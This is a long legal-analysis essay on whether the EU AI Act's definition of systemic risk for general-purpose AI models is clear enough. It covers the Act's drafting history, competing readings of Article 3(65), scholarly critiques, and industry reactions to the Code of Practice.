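# Legal Certainty and the Definition of Systemic Risk in the EU AI Act

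## The law, the duty and the objection

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products and services, which it sorts by how dangerous their use is. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. The other levels are high risk (CV-sorting software, for instance), limited risk, and minimal or no risk.

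A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the models underlying products such as ChatGPT. They can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The Act requires providers of the most capable models, meaning the companies that develop them and place them on the EU market, to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Critics argue that the Act's definition of systemic risk is too open for providers to know what they must do. They appeal to legal certainty, the general principle of EU law that rules must be clear and precise, and that those bound by them must be able to foresee how they apply.

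### How models came into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on models. As Kutterer (2024) recounts in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission had in mind narrow models, each trained for one task such as classifying images, and it expected the maker of a high-risk product to get the information it needed from its suppliers. The member states then changed their position more than once as the Council's presidency rotated. Slovenia's presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, and France's added a new title for it. In December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Council adopted a text under the Czech presidency that extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI and left the details to a later Commission act.

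The European Parliament moved more slowly and had time to react. Its position of June 2023 placed duties directly on "foundation models", the usual name at the time. On 8 December 2023, negotiators reached a political agreement that introduced a new category, systemic risk. The negotiators drew partly on the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which uses the same term for the largest platforms without defining it. A month after the deal, before the final text was public, Kutterer called for more clarity about what makes a risk systemic.

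Haste may explain a loose definition, but it does not settle whether the definition is unlawful. That depends on the text.

### From definition to duty

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model, excluding models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises when a developer releases a more capable model.

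Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", due either to "their reach" or to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society at large. It must also be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model to the firms that build on it. Lawyers disagree about how these pieces fit together. Point 2 separately defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Neither definition quantifies probability or severity.

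Under Article 51, a model carries extra duties if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also decide that a model carries these duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the criteria for this decision include capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools.

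Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. When notifying, it may argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the model stays in the class. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can request a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

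Nobody has to identify an actual systemic risk before a model becomes a "model with systemic risk". Capability is enough. The definition in point 65 plays a small part in the exceptional argument under Article 52, where the provider has to show that no such risk is present. Its main work comes in Article 55, which adds four duties to those that every provider of a general-purpose model owes:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
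- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The dispute is about the duty to assess and mitigate. What a provider must assess depends entirely on point 65. How far it must mitigate is unclear, because the duty on systemic risk has no qualifier like the "adequate" level of protection required by the cybersecurity duty. Read literally, "mitigate" could mean that cutting a risk by one per cent is enough, or that a provider must do more even after cutting it by 99 per cent. Neither reading is sensible, but Article 55 does not set a level between them.

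The Act's preamble contains numbered paragraphs, called recitals, that explain the reasons for the rules. Recital 110 offers some guidance by giving examples of systemic risks, which "include, but are not limited to", major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The list also includes chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of human control, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Providers can tell from this list that many risks may count as systemic, but not which ones fall outside the definition.

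### Coverage and content

People who complain that these rules are uncertain tend to conflate two questions. The question of coverage is whether the Act treats a provider's model as a model with systemic risk. The question of content is which risks the provider must then assess and how far it must reduce them.

Most large developers can be fairly sure whether the rules cover them. Recital 112 notes that training a model takes considerable planning, including the allocation of computing resources in advance, so a provider can tell beforehand whether its model will meet the threshold. Other cases are harder, such as when a firm modifies someone else's model. The Commission addressed such cases in non-binding guidelines published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines give examples of who counts as the provider and what counts as placing on the market,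 and they clarify when a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties.

Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act makes systemic risk an open-ended and shifting category. Part of his case concerns coverage, which depends on the computing threshold and the capability criteria. Another part concerns content, because the Act leaves private companies to decide what the risks are. Both may be real faults, but the objection about content is the serious one. A company far above the threshold already knows that the Act applies, so a better threshold would not help it. The statute still does not give it a closed list of risks or a level at which it may stop.

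### Fines and dates

Under Article 101 the Commission may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. In setting the amount, it must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and take account of commitments the provider made in a code of practice. The same ceiling applies to a provider that withholds requested information, refuses access to its model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested.

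A fine also requires a finding that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". It is hard to call a company negligent for overlooking a risk if it could not have worked out that the risk counted as systemic. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine, and according to Recital 169 it can review all Commission decisions under the Act.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes special rules for models already on the market by then, and Article 111(3) gives their providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026),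 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In the year before these powers began, nobody could fine providers for breaching the duties, and providers could ask what the duties meant but had no enforcement decisions to guide them.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the fining powers took effect. Among other things, it postpones the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It leaves the systemic-risk chain (points 63 to 65 of Article 3 and Articles 51, 52, 55 and 101) as the legislature wrote it in 2024.

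The change most relevant to the dispute is in Article 56, on codes of practice. Until July the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal instrument, and so give it general validity across the Union. The new Article 56(6) removes that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the assessment. According to the amending law's recitals, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. However, Article 55(2) still mentions an "approved" code, which presumably now means one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

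The amendments also give the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. They require that the Office have adequate resources.

Parliament and the Council rewrote Article 3's definition of "safety component", a term that helps decide which AI systems are high-risk, because the old wording lacked "the necessary clarity" for providers to classify their own systems. This is a little awkward for the Act's defenders, because it means the legislature accepted that a definition in Article 3 can be too unclear for the companies that have to apply it. The legislature left point 65 unchanged, which could be read as neglect or as approval. Neither inference is strong, since the amending law dealt mostly with high-risk systems.

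### The objection as an argument

Critics put the objection in different ways. As an argument it has four premises:

1. The definition of systemic risk does not tell a provider which risks count.
2. EU law requires a duty to be foreseeable if breaching it can lead to a fine.
3. Guidelines and codes of practice do not lawfully fill the gap.
4. The pace of technological change does not excuse it.

The objection rests on the claims about the definition and about EU law. The claims about guidelines and technology are meant to rule out the two obvious replies. A defender needs to refute only one of the four claims, though each is partly a matter of degree.

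No statute lists every case, and the provider of a leading model can hardly doubt that help with building a biological weapon falls within the definition of systemic risk. The critics need to show that many cases are uncertain and that ordinary legal interpretation would settle few of them. A related problem is that Article 55 does not say when a provider has done enough to mitigate a risk. This gap is separate from the definition, but a provider faces both at once.

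The premise about EU law depends on how much foreseeability the courts require. A rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs a lawyer to apply it, and some doubt about borderline cases is normal in any law.

The premise about guidelines and codes depends on the word "lawfully". The Code of Practice, a voluntary text of July 2025, gives companies that sign it a good deal of practical help, but whether it can make the statutory duty itself more certain is a separate question. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard from a European standards body, creates a legal presumption that a provider complies. No such standard exists for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not even requested one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must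 show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and it has to go back to the definition to judge what is adequate.

As for technology, defenders reply that a fixed list of risks from 2023 would have been out of date before anyone enforced it. Critics can respond that the legislature had a way to keep precise rules current and used it for the rules on which models are covered. Article 51(3) has the Commission update the computing threshold and the benchmarks through delegated acts, which are binding secondary rules, and Article 52(4) lets it update the designation criteria in the same way. The legislature created no delegated power to specify the risks that a provider must assess. A defender may answer that a numerical threshold is easier to update than a list of harms.

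Suppose all four premises hold. What follows is still open, and critics' conclusions differ a great deal in strength.

The most ambitious claim is that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks violates legal certainty as such, and that the Court of Justice should declare it invalid. If the Court accepted this invalidity claim, every provider would be free of the duty. The claim depends on the definition of systemic risk being worded so openly that a provider cannot identify even the core cases, so a handful of clear applications would badly weaken it.

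Under the no-fine claim, the duty remains in force, but the Commission may not fine a provider for failing to assess or reduce a risk if the provider could not have known at the time that the Act required it to. The uncertainty only has to exist for the risk in question. The claim can rely on Article 101's requirement of intention or negligence and on the Court's power under that article to cancel a fine. It is also compatible with the Commission requesting specific measures from the provider under Article 93 and fining it for ignoring them, because a clear request gives the provider the notice that the Act did not.

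The drafting claim, the last one, is that the provision is lawful but badly written. It requires the premise about the definition, as well as better wording that the legislature could have chosen, and it is addressed to the legislature, not the Court. Carey comes closest to this position. He argues that the rules undermine the Act's goal of legal certainty, but also writes that regulating these models remains essential.

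People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another. A compliance officer's complaint that she cannot tell what Article 55 requires is direct evidence for the drafting claim. It supports the no-fine claim only if a well-advised company in her position would have been equally unable to tell, and it provides very little support for the invalidity claim.

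## What the definition leaves open

The objection rests on the premise that a provider cannot tell from the definition of systemic risk which risks it must assess. How each phrase is open matters a great deal, because a court can settle some doubts with a single judgment but can do very little about others.

Article 3(65), together with the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64), is open in four ways:

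- **Ambiguity.** A phrase has two or more distinct meanings. The main example is a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and "the Union market" is another. A court ends an ambiguity by choosing a meaning.
- **Vagueness.** A phrase has one meaning but no sharp boundary, like "significant impact" and "at scale". Courts can narrow vagueness case by case, but some always remains.
- **Value judgement.** Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its effect on "society as a whole" is negative.
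- **A moving reference point.** The definition measures a model against the "most advanced" ones, and next year other models will hold that place.

### Three readings of "specific to"

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find three meanings that the words "specific to" can bear.

Under the narrowest reading, which could be called the category reading, a risk counts as systemic only if that type of risk arises only with the most advanced models. Support for cyberattacks, for disinformation campaigns and for bioterrorism are types of risk in this sense, and older models already pose all three to some degree. The category reading would therefore exclude most of the risks that people worry about.

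On the level reading, an existing type of risk is systemic if the combination of probability and severity that the Act calls risk is significantly higher for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. An older chatbot and a leading one may both tell a would-be attacker something about nerve agents, but if the leading one gives far more useful help, the risk is systemic. It also follows, as Hacker and colleagues accept, that a risk roughly equal in old and new models is not systemic, even if it is high in absolute terms.

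The presence reading is the widest. Under it, a risk counts as systemic if it comes from capabilities that the most advanced models have, whether or not other models have them too. Those capabilities would include writing text and generating images, so almost anything that can go wrong with a model's output could be a systemic risk.

The category and level readings differ less than they seem to, because a category can be wide or narrow. "Help with biological weapons" is an old category, but "help that takes a beginner through every step of making one" may be a new one. Anyone who describes the risk narrowly enough can get the result of the level reading while claiming to apply the category reading.

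### Three risks under the three readings

The table applies each reading to three risks, assuming that each risk meets the rest of the definition. "Duty" means the duty to assess and mitigate under Article 55.

| Risk | Category reading | Level reading | Presence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | No duty: older models give some help too | Duty, if the most advanced models give an attacker markedly more help | Duty |
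| Large-scale discrimination | No duty: older models discriminate too | Disputed: the evidence on bias and model size is mixed | Duty |
| False output at scale | No duty: older models produce it too | Probably no duty: error rates fall as models advance | Duty |

A provider with one model would have to deal with none of these risks on the category reading and all three on the presence reading. On the level reading, whether it would have to deal with a risk depends on the evidence, which is different for each one.

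For biological weapons, the provider has to measure how much more its model helps an attacker than older models do. This is hard, but it is at least clear what to measure.

It is harder to say whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues describe the research on bias and model size as mixed. Work at Anthropic suggested that larger models trained with feedback can show less of some explicit biases. Kumar and colleagues studied more than 50 models in 2024 and found that implicit bias seems to grow with size, for instance in the Llama and GPT families. Jeong and colleagues found in the same year that larger models are not necessarily fairer. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, mainly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage.

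The weakness in this argument is that wide use is not a capability. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an outside study for the Commission's science service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when very many people use one model. A slight slant in its answers may hardly affect one user, but across millions of users it can shift what a society believes. They stress that a model does not have to be at the technological frontier to have this effect, since any reasonably capable language model can be biased. If that is right, the risk grows with the number of users, and a popular mid-range model could pose more of it than an advanced model with few customers. A provider could then argue that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

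False output follows the opposite trend, becoming rarer in larger and newer models, according to research that Hacker and colleagues cite. In a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues on systematic reviews of research, GPT-3.5 hallucinated (made up) 40 per cent of the references it gave, against 29 per cent for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the figures illustrate the level reading. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, GPT-4's false references would pose the greater risk only if each did on average about 38 per cent more harm. For false output in general, harm could increase that much because a better model writes more convincingly and may back its errors with plausible sources. Hacker and colleagues think this leaves "a narrow road" at best to treating hallucination as a systemic risk.

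More surprisingly, they conclude that climate damage is a systemic risk under the Act because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. The level of harm is indeed higher with these models, but the harm comes from running the computers and would be the same if the models were useless. It is therefore doubtful that the risk is specific to the models' *capabilities*, and a provider that fully understood the level reading could still misclassify it.

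### The Union market and "their reach"

A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on "the Union market". Hacker and colleagues distinguish two readings of these words.

On the economic reading, the impact must be commercial, such as lost trade, distorted competition or damaged industries. The Act's history partly supports this reading. Its legal basis includes Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the internal market, and its structure comes from product safety law. But the Digital Services Act is also based on Article 114, and its rules on systemic risk do not require any market impact.

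On the constitutional reading, law creates the Union market, and fundamental rights are part of its structure. A serious violation of those rights is therefore an impact on the market, even if no one suffers a financial loss. Hacker and colleagues prefer this reading, citing the Act's aims, which include protecting fundamental rights, and the definition itself, in which the market impact may be "due to" negative effects on those rights. They concede that the wording is not conclusive, since it still seems to require a separate impact on the market.

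The choice of reading may not matter much for discrimination. Biased hiring software keeps good candidates out of jobs, and biased credit scoring denies credit to people who would repay it, so discrimination can meet the economic reading too. The choice matters more for harm to democratic debate or to a person's reputation. On the economic reading, a provider that found its model could help to sway an election would have to show how this would damage the economy before the risk counted as systemic.

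In the next words, "due to their reach", "their" could refer to the capabilities or to the models. Presumably it means the models, since capabilities have no users. On that reading, the definition ties systemic risk to what the best models can do but also lets the impact come from how widely a model is used. *Recital 111* on the European Commission's site has the same tension within one sentence, which starts from the idea that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" and then treats a model's market impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

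*Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy* (Theodoros Karathanasis, Chair AI Regulation research group, 2025) adds that "high-impact" and "significant impact" are partly redundant, which may lead readers to confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effect on the market. The drafters could probably have avoided this confusion by using a different word.

### "Significant" and "at scale"

The one number in the Act that bears on what is significant appears in Annex XIII, which lists criteria that the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This threshold measures how far the model has spread, not the size of any particular risk. A provider could use it as a rough guide to "significant impact", but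 the Act contains no instruction to do so.

Even a model's spread is hard to measure. Röttger and colleagues propose counting the people who interact with a model directly, for instance by typing questions into a chatbot. They leave out people who only read what a model has written, because otherwise every internet user might be within reach of the major models. The regulator would still have to decide how many requests (N) over what period (T) make someone a user, because the proposed formula leaves both numbers open. A firm that buys access to a model for its own app also counts as a single user, however many customers it serves.

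The harms have no common unit of measurement. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* points out that a risk to health may concern one person and appear fairly quickly, whereas a risk to democracy may develop over decades and affect the political participation of millions. The word "significant" has to cover both. Recital 110 gives some indication of scale by mentioning chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city", but this is an upper limit, and a provider needs to know the lower one.

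The definition requires that the risk can spread "at scale" and "across the value chain". Hacker and colleagues describe this as vertical spread, from the model into the services that firms build on it. They contrast it with the Digital Services Act, which concerns horizontal spread from user to user. Suppose a company offers its model only through its own chatbot, and users pass a harmful output on to each other. The harm has spread, but whether it has spread across the value chain depends on whether one company and its customers can count as a chain.

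### Effects that people judge differently

Facts alone cannot settle whether an effect is "negative", as some of the risks described by Röttger and colleagues illustrate. One is a model that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever a user asks about it, and another is a model that favours American cultural norms and gradually makes European societies more alike. Researchers could in principle measure both tendencies, but they could not measure whether a society with less appetite for regulating AI is worse off. A company and a regulator may well disagree on that.

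The same problem arises under the Digital Services Act, whose list of systemic risks includes effects on fundamental rights and "civic discourse". Griffin (2025), in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, describes the list as broad and ambiguous enough to cover a huge range of policy issues. According to Hacker and colleagues, she argues that turning such concepts into concrete measures requires normative choices, which regulators, platforms, experts and civil society will struggle over. She also reports a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the key systemic risks, so people can agree on a central case even when the wording is value-laden.

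Michele Loi, Matteo Fabbri and Andrea Ferrario make a related argument in *Regulating the Undefined* (2025), which deals mainly with the Digital Services Act and has an appendix on the AI Act. They describe what they call the convergence problem. As Hacker and colleagues summarise it, computer scientists, social scientists, risk engineers and lawyers can each identify and model systemic risks legitimately yet reach incompatible results. Neither regulators nor platforms have a principled method for reconciling these results.

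In finance, systemic risk usually means the breakdown of a whole system, such as when one failing bank pulls down others. Scholars of complex systems also look for cascades. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* criticises the Act for more or less equating systemic risk with "large-scale harm" and so missing how failures spread unpredictably between connected systems. This is a little unfair, because the article quotes the part of the definition about negative effects but omits the part about propagation along the value chain. Still, such propagation is not the same as a cascade, and an expert in cascades would list different risks from an expert in weapons or equality law.

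Hacker and colleagues propose their own test for systemic risk, based on the scale of the harm, whether it is collective, whether it is reversible, and how complex its causes are. Hallucinations generally count as systemic under that test but, by their analysis, barely do under the Act's definition. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects that the Act treats systemic risk as a stable regulatory concept when technical experts and people who work on governance still dispute it.

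Disagreement among experts does not necessarily make a legal duty uncertain. If the law accepts any competent method, a provider can comply by choosing one and documenting it. The disagreement becomes a serious problem if the AI Office rejects a risk assessment because it left out a risk that only another discipline would have found. A provider cannot tell from the definition whether that will happen.

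### The "most advanced" models

A provider that wants to know whether its model has high-impact capabilities must compare it with the most advanced models, most of which belong to its competitors. Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem". When a more advanced model is released, an older one may no longer qualify, even though its capabilities, users and dangers have not changed. If progress stalls and many models are about equally capable, it becomes unclear which are the most advanced.

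The computing threshold reduces this problem in practice, since a model trained with more than 10^25 operations stays above the threshold whatever competitors release. But the threshold only creates a presumption that a model is covered. It does not help with the risks that a covered provider has to assess, where the moving frontier causes more problems than Hacker and colleagues' example suggests.

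On the level reading, a provider has to show whether a risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. The Act does not specify which less advanced ones, so its wording allows a comparison with either the previous generation or an earlier one. For example, if a risk grows by 20 per cent with each generation, and an increase counts as significant only when the risk doubles, the choice of comparison changes the result. The risk never qualifies when compared with the previous generation, but it does when compared with models four generations back, because it has slightly more than doubled since then.

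On the level reading, a risk also stops being specific to the frontier if less advanced models become as dangerous as the leading ones. More dangerous models would then be in circulation, but fewer providers would have a duty to deal with them. Hacker and colleagues give the example of "nudification", the use of image models to make fake nude pictures of real people. The level reading tends to exclude it because models well behind the frontier also do this well.

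A simple measure of capability could make the frontier easier to locate. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest building one by combining results from many existing benchmarks. They use principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the few underlying scores that explain most of the differences between models. Their study belongs to the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, whose contents are not the Commission's position. With such a measure, a provider could see where its model stands, but would still not know how close to the top is close enough, or how much more dangerous a capable model is than a weaker one.

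### Examples without an end

Because the definition is abstract, a provider will look to the examples in Recital 110. The recital gives some support for all three risks in the table, since it mentions biological risks, harmful bias and discrimination, and the dissemination of false content. "False content" might mean deliberate disinformation rather than a model's own mistakes, but the text does not distinguish between them.

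The recital's list of risks is not exhaustive, and its more specific examples are only those that international approaches have identified "so far". A provider also cannot safely assume that every item on the list belongs in its assessment, because the recital concerns risks that general-purpose models "could" pose, and each risk must still meet the definition.

The items also differ in kind. Major accidents and damage to public health are harms. A model copying itself is a behaviour that may or may not lead to harm. Lower barriers to developing weapons are a cause of harm. The recital then adds conditions that influence risk, including the model's reliability, its autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. A provider could organise its assessment around any of these kinds of item and produce a quite different list of risks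 each time.

The recital includes bias "with risks to individuals, communities or societies" among systemic risks, but Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the Union market and the possibility of spread at scale. Presumably a risk to individuals counts only if it affects a great many of them. This reading is sensible, but providers have to infer it.

### Carey's argument that the law makes uncertainty permanent

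The difficulties so far concern particular words, and better drafting might have avoided some of them. Carey argues that the Act has a more fundamental problem because it makes scientists' uncertainty about AI a lasting part of the law. He calls this the institutionalisation of uncertainty.

Carey first argues that a law based on risk depends on experts to identify the dangers, and that general-purpose models are so new that experts may not know what those dangers are. Courts and regulators then have to decide which scientific claims to accept, and they may choose badly. Carey gives an example of a precise rule based on insecure knowledge, taken from a book on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. EU law regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the premise, because catching the big fish removed the ones most likely to breed more big fish.

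Carey draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to describe a dilemma in regulation. Regulators cannot adapt detailed rules when something unexpected happens, but companies cannot anticipate what the law requires of them if its rules are loose or the legislature leaves decisions for later. Carey thinks the Act's flexible parts create this uncertainty for companies. They also leave much of the work of defining risks to providers.

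The Act judges new models by a computing threshold and a standard of the "most advanced" models, both of which come from observing existing models. Any revision will also come after the developments that prompt it. Carey concludes that companies get only "a type of procedural predictability". They can know who will change the rules and how, but not what the rules will be.

Carey borrows from Luhmann the idea of an empty formula, a legal phrase that leaves every decision open while giving the impression that something is happening. He applies it to the Act's thresholds and the duties that follow from them because in his view they do not make clear what systemic risk is or which risks the law is meant to prevent.

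The threshold of 10^25 operations is meant to decide which models the rules cover, and for that purpose it is about as definite as law gets. Carey's charge of emptiness is strongest here, since a provider can learn nothing from the number about biological weapons or discrimination, but Carey's argument depends on the charge least here. The claim about looking backward is also weaker than it seems, because a provider can look up how its competitors' existing models perform. A benchmark taken from the past may therefore be easier to foresee than one that depends on a forecast.

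Carey's argument is stronger against the duty to assess risks, for which the Act gives no number. Even so, "empty" is too strong a word for Article 3(65), which names the interests at stake and requires a link to advanced capabilities. A phrase with no content could not have produced the different results in the table. Carey does show convincingly that some of the uncertainty would remain even with better drafting, because the drafters did not know which risks would turn out to be serious.

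### What interpretation can settle

Defenders of the Act can reply that courts interpret an unclear provision by looking at its wording, its context in the law and its purpose. These methods often rule out readings that at first seem possible.

The category reading fails because it would remove cyberattacks and bioterrorism from the definition, since older models can also assist with them, and would leave Article 55 with very little effect. It also fits badly with the Act's definition of risk, which concerns probability and severity, and with Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with capabilities and therefore have levels.

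The presence reading also has problems. In ordinary language, a feature that many models share is not "specific to" the best of them. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if the ability to write any text were enough. Hacker and colleagues add that both the Code of Practice and the Commission guidelines are based on a narrower notion of capability. Those texts are from 2025 and do not bind the courts, but the case against the presence reading does not depend on them. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the level reading prevails. Their conclusion carries some weight because they would have preferred a more open definition and think the law should drop the restriction to advanced models.

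A court could arrive at something closer to the presence reading if it gave more weight to two passages in Recital 110. The recital includes false and discriminatory content among its examples, and it states that systemic risks increase with reach as well as with capabilities. The level reading is the best of the three, but a careful provider could not treat it as certain.

Arguments from purpose can also create doubt where the wording is clear. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the text requires nothing more. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also pose actual systemic risk, since a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might pose none. Their reading would make classification depend on the uncertain definition of systemic risk. But Article 52 already covers their example by letting the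 provider argue that its model exceptionally presents no such risk. The literal reading of Article 51 is therefore workable and more certain.

If the level reading prevails, it resolves an ambiguity, but the definition remains vague. Providers would know that they must compare levels of risk, but not which older models to compare with or how large a difference is "significant". The reading may also affect how far mitigation has to go. If only the increase over older models makes a risk systemic, a provider could argue that it has done enough once it has brought the risk back down to their level. The definition supports both this argument and a regulator's reply that the whole risk is systemic once the increase is large enough.

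These open questions matter little for some risks. If a leading model gives an attacker far more help with a biological weapon than its predecessors did, the risk counts on both the level and the presence reading, and no well-advised provider could claim to be surprised. It is harder to determine whether discrimination counts. A provider would have to know how bias changes as models advance, which researchers disagree about, and whether wide use can make a risk specific to a capability, which lawyers may also disagree about.

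## What companies and lawyers object to, and what uncertainty costs

Companies that develop AI models and the lawyers who advise them complain of legal uncertainty. Often they mean something other than the definition of systemic risk, such as the copyright rules or the Code of Practice itself, so only some of their complaints are evidence that a provider cannot tell which risks count as systemic.

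The companies and lawyers who object have interests at stake. Developers pay for compliance and risk fines, trade associations represent those developers, and law firms sell advice on rules that clients find hard to read. They may still be right, but the changes they request are more informative than the strength of their complaints.

### Meta's refusal and the pattern of signatures

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code of Practice, Meta announced that it would not sign. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, as saying that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers". He also objected to measures that in his view go far beyond the Act (see also *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, Bloomberg Law, 2025).

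Kaplan blamed the Code for the uncertainty, not the Act, and he cited no provision in that sentence. His refusal is also an odd response to a vague definition. A provider that stays out of the Code must still satisfy the European Commission by other means, so if Meta's main worry were that the definition is too vague, refusing the Code would leave it with little other guidance. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had already made clear that signatories could opt out of individual chapters, so Meta did not have to accept the whole Code.

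*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a June 2026 New York Times report that Meta was also the only major US developer not submitting its AI for federal review. Meta may be generally reluctant to let governments inspect its models, though two refusals are weak evidence of that.

Most of Meta's competitors signed the code. The Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the others are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so their signatures are weak evidence about the chapter on systemic risk.

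Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. It announced that it "supports AI safety", as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported. On copyright and transparency, it has to show the Commission by other means that it complies. xAI therefore accepted guidance on the supposedly unclear duty and rejected guidance on the others. This doesn't necessarily count against the objection, because a company might sign that chapter because the statute has so little detail on systemic risk.

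A company's signature on the EU code of practice is poor evidence that it finds the rules clear, because companies had other reasons to sign. Those that decline lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

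Mistral signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, although it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay, which the Commission refused (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). More than 50 business leaders signed that request, according to the World Internet Conference (2025), and complained of "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex" regulation. Overlap and complexity are different problems from a vague definition, because a complex rule can still be definite.

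### Copyright is a separate complaint

Industry groups often cite copyright when they explain what they find uncertain. On the day the final Code was released, Boniface de Champris, policy manager at CCIA Europe, the European office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the copyright chapter created "additional legal uncertainty", for instance through vague processes for developing new ways for rightsholders to opt out. CCIA Europe accepted that the drafters had streamlined the measures in the Safety and Security chapter for greater clarity, but still found them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", especially on external evaluations.

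Google divided its complaints in a similar way. The German Bundestag's lobby register publishes position papers that companies send to politicians and ministries. Several of the papers on the Code don't name an author, but the register entries for Google and Microsoft show which papers each company filed. On 17 February 2025, Google sent the finance ministry a two-page paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. On copyright, it objected to "unclear" checks on where training data comes from and to the liability that could follow. On systemic risk, it objected to compulsory third-party risk assessments. A one-page German version for members of the Bundestag, *AI Act Code of Practice*, makes the same division.

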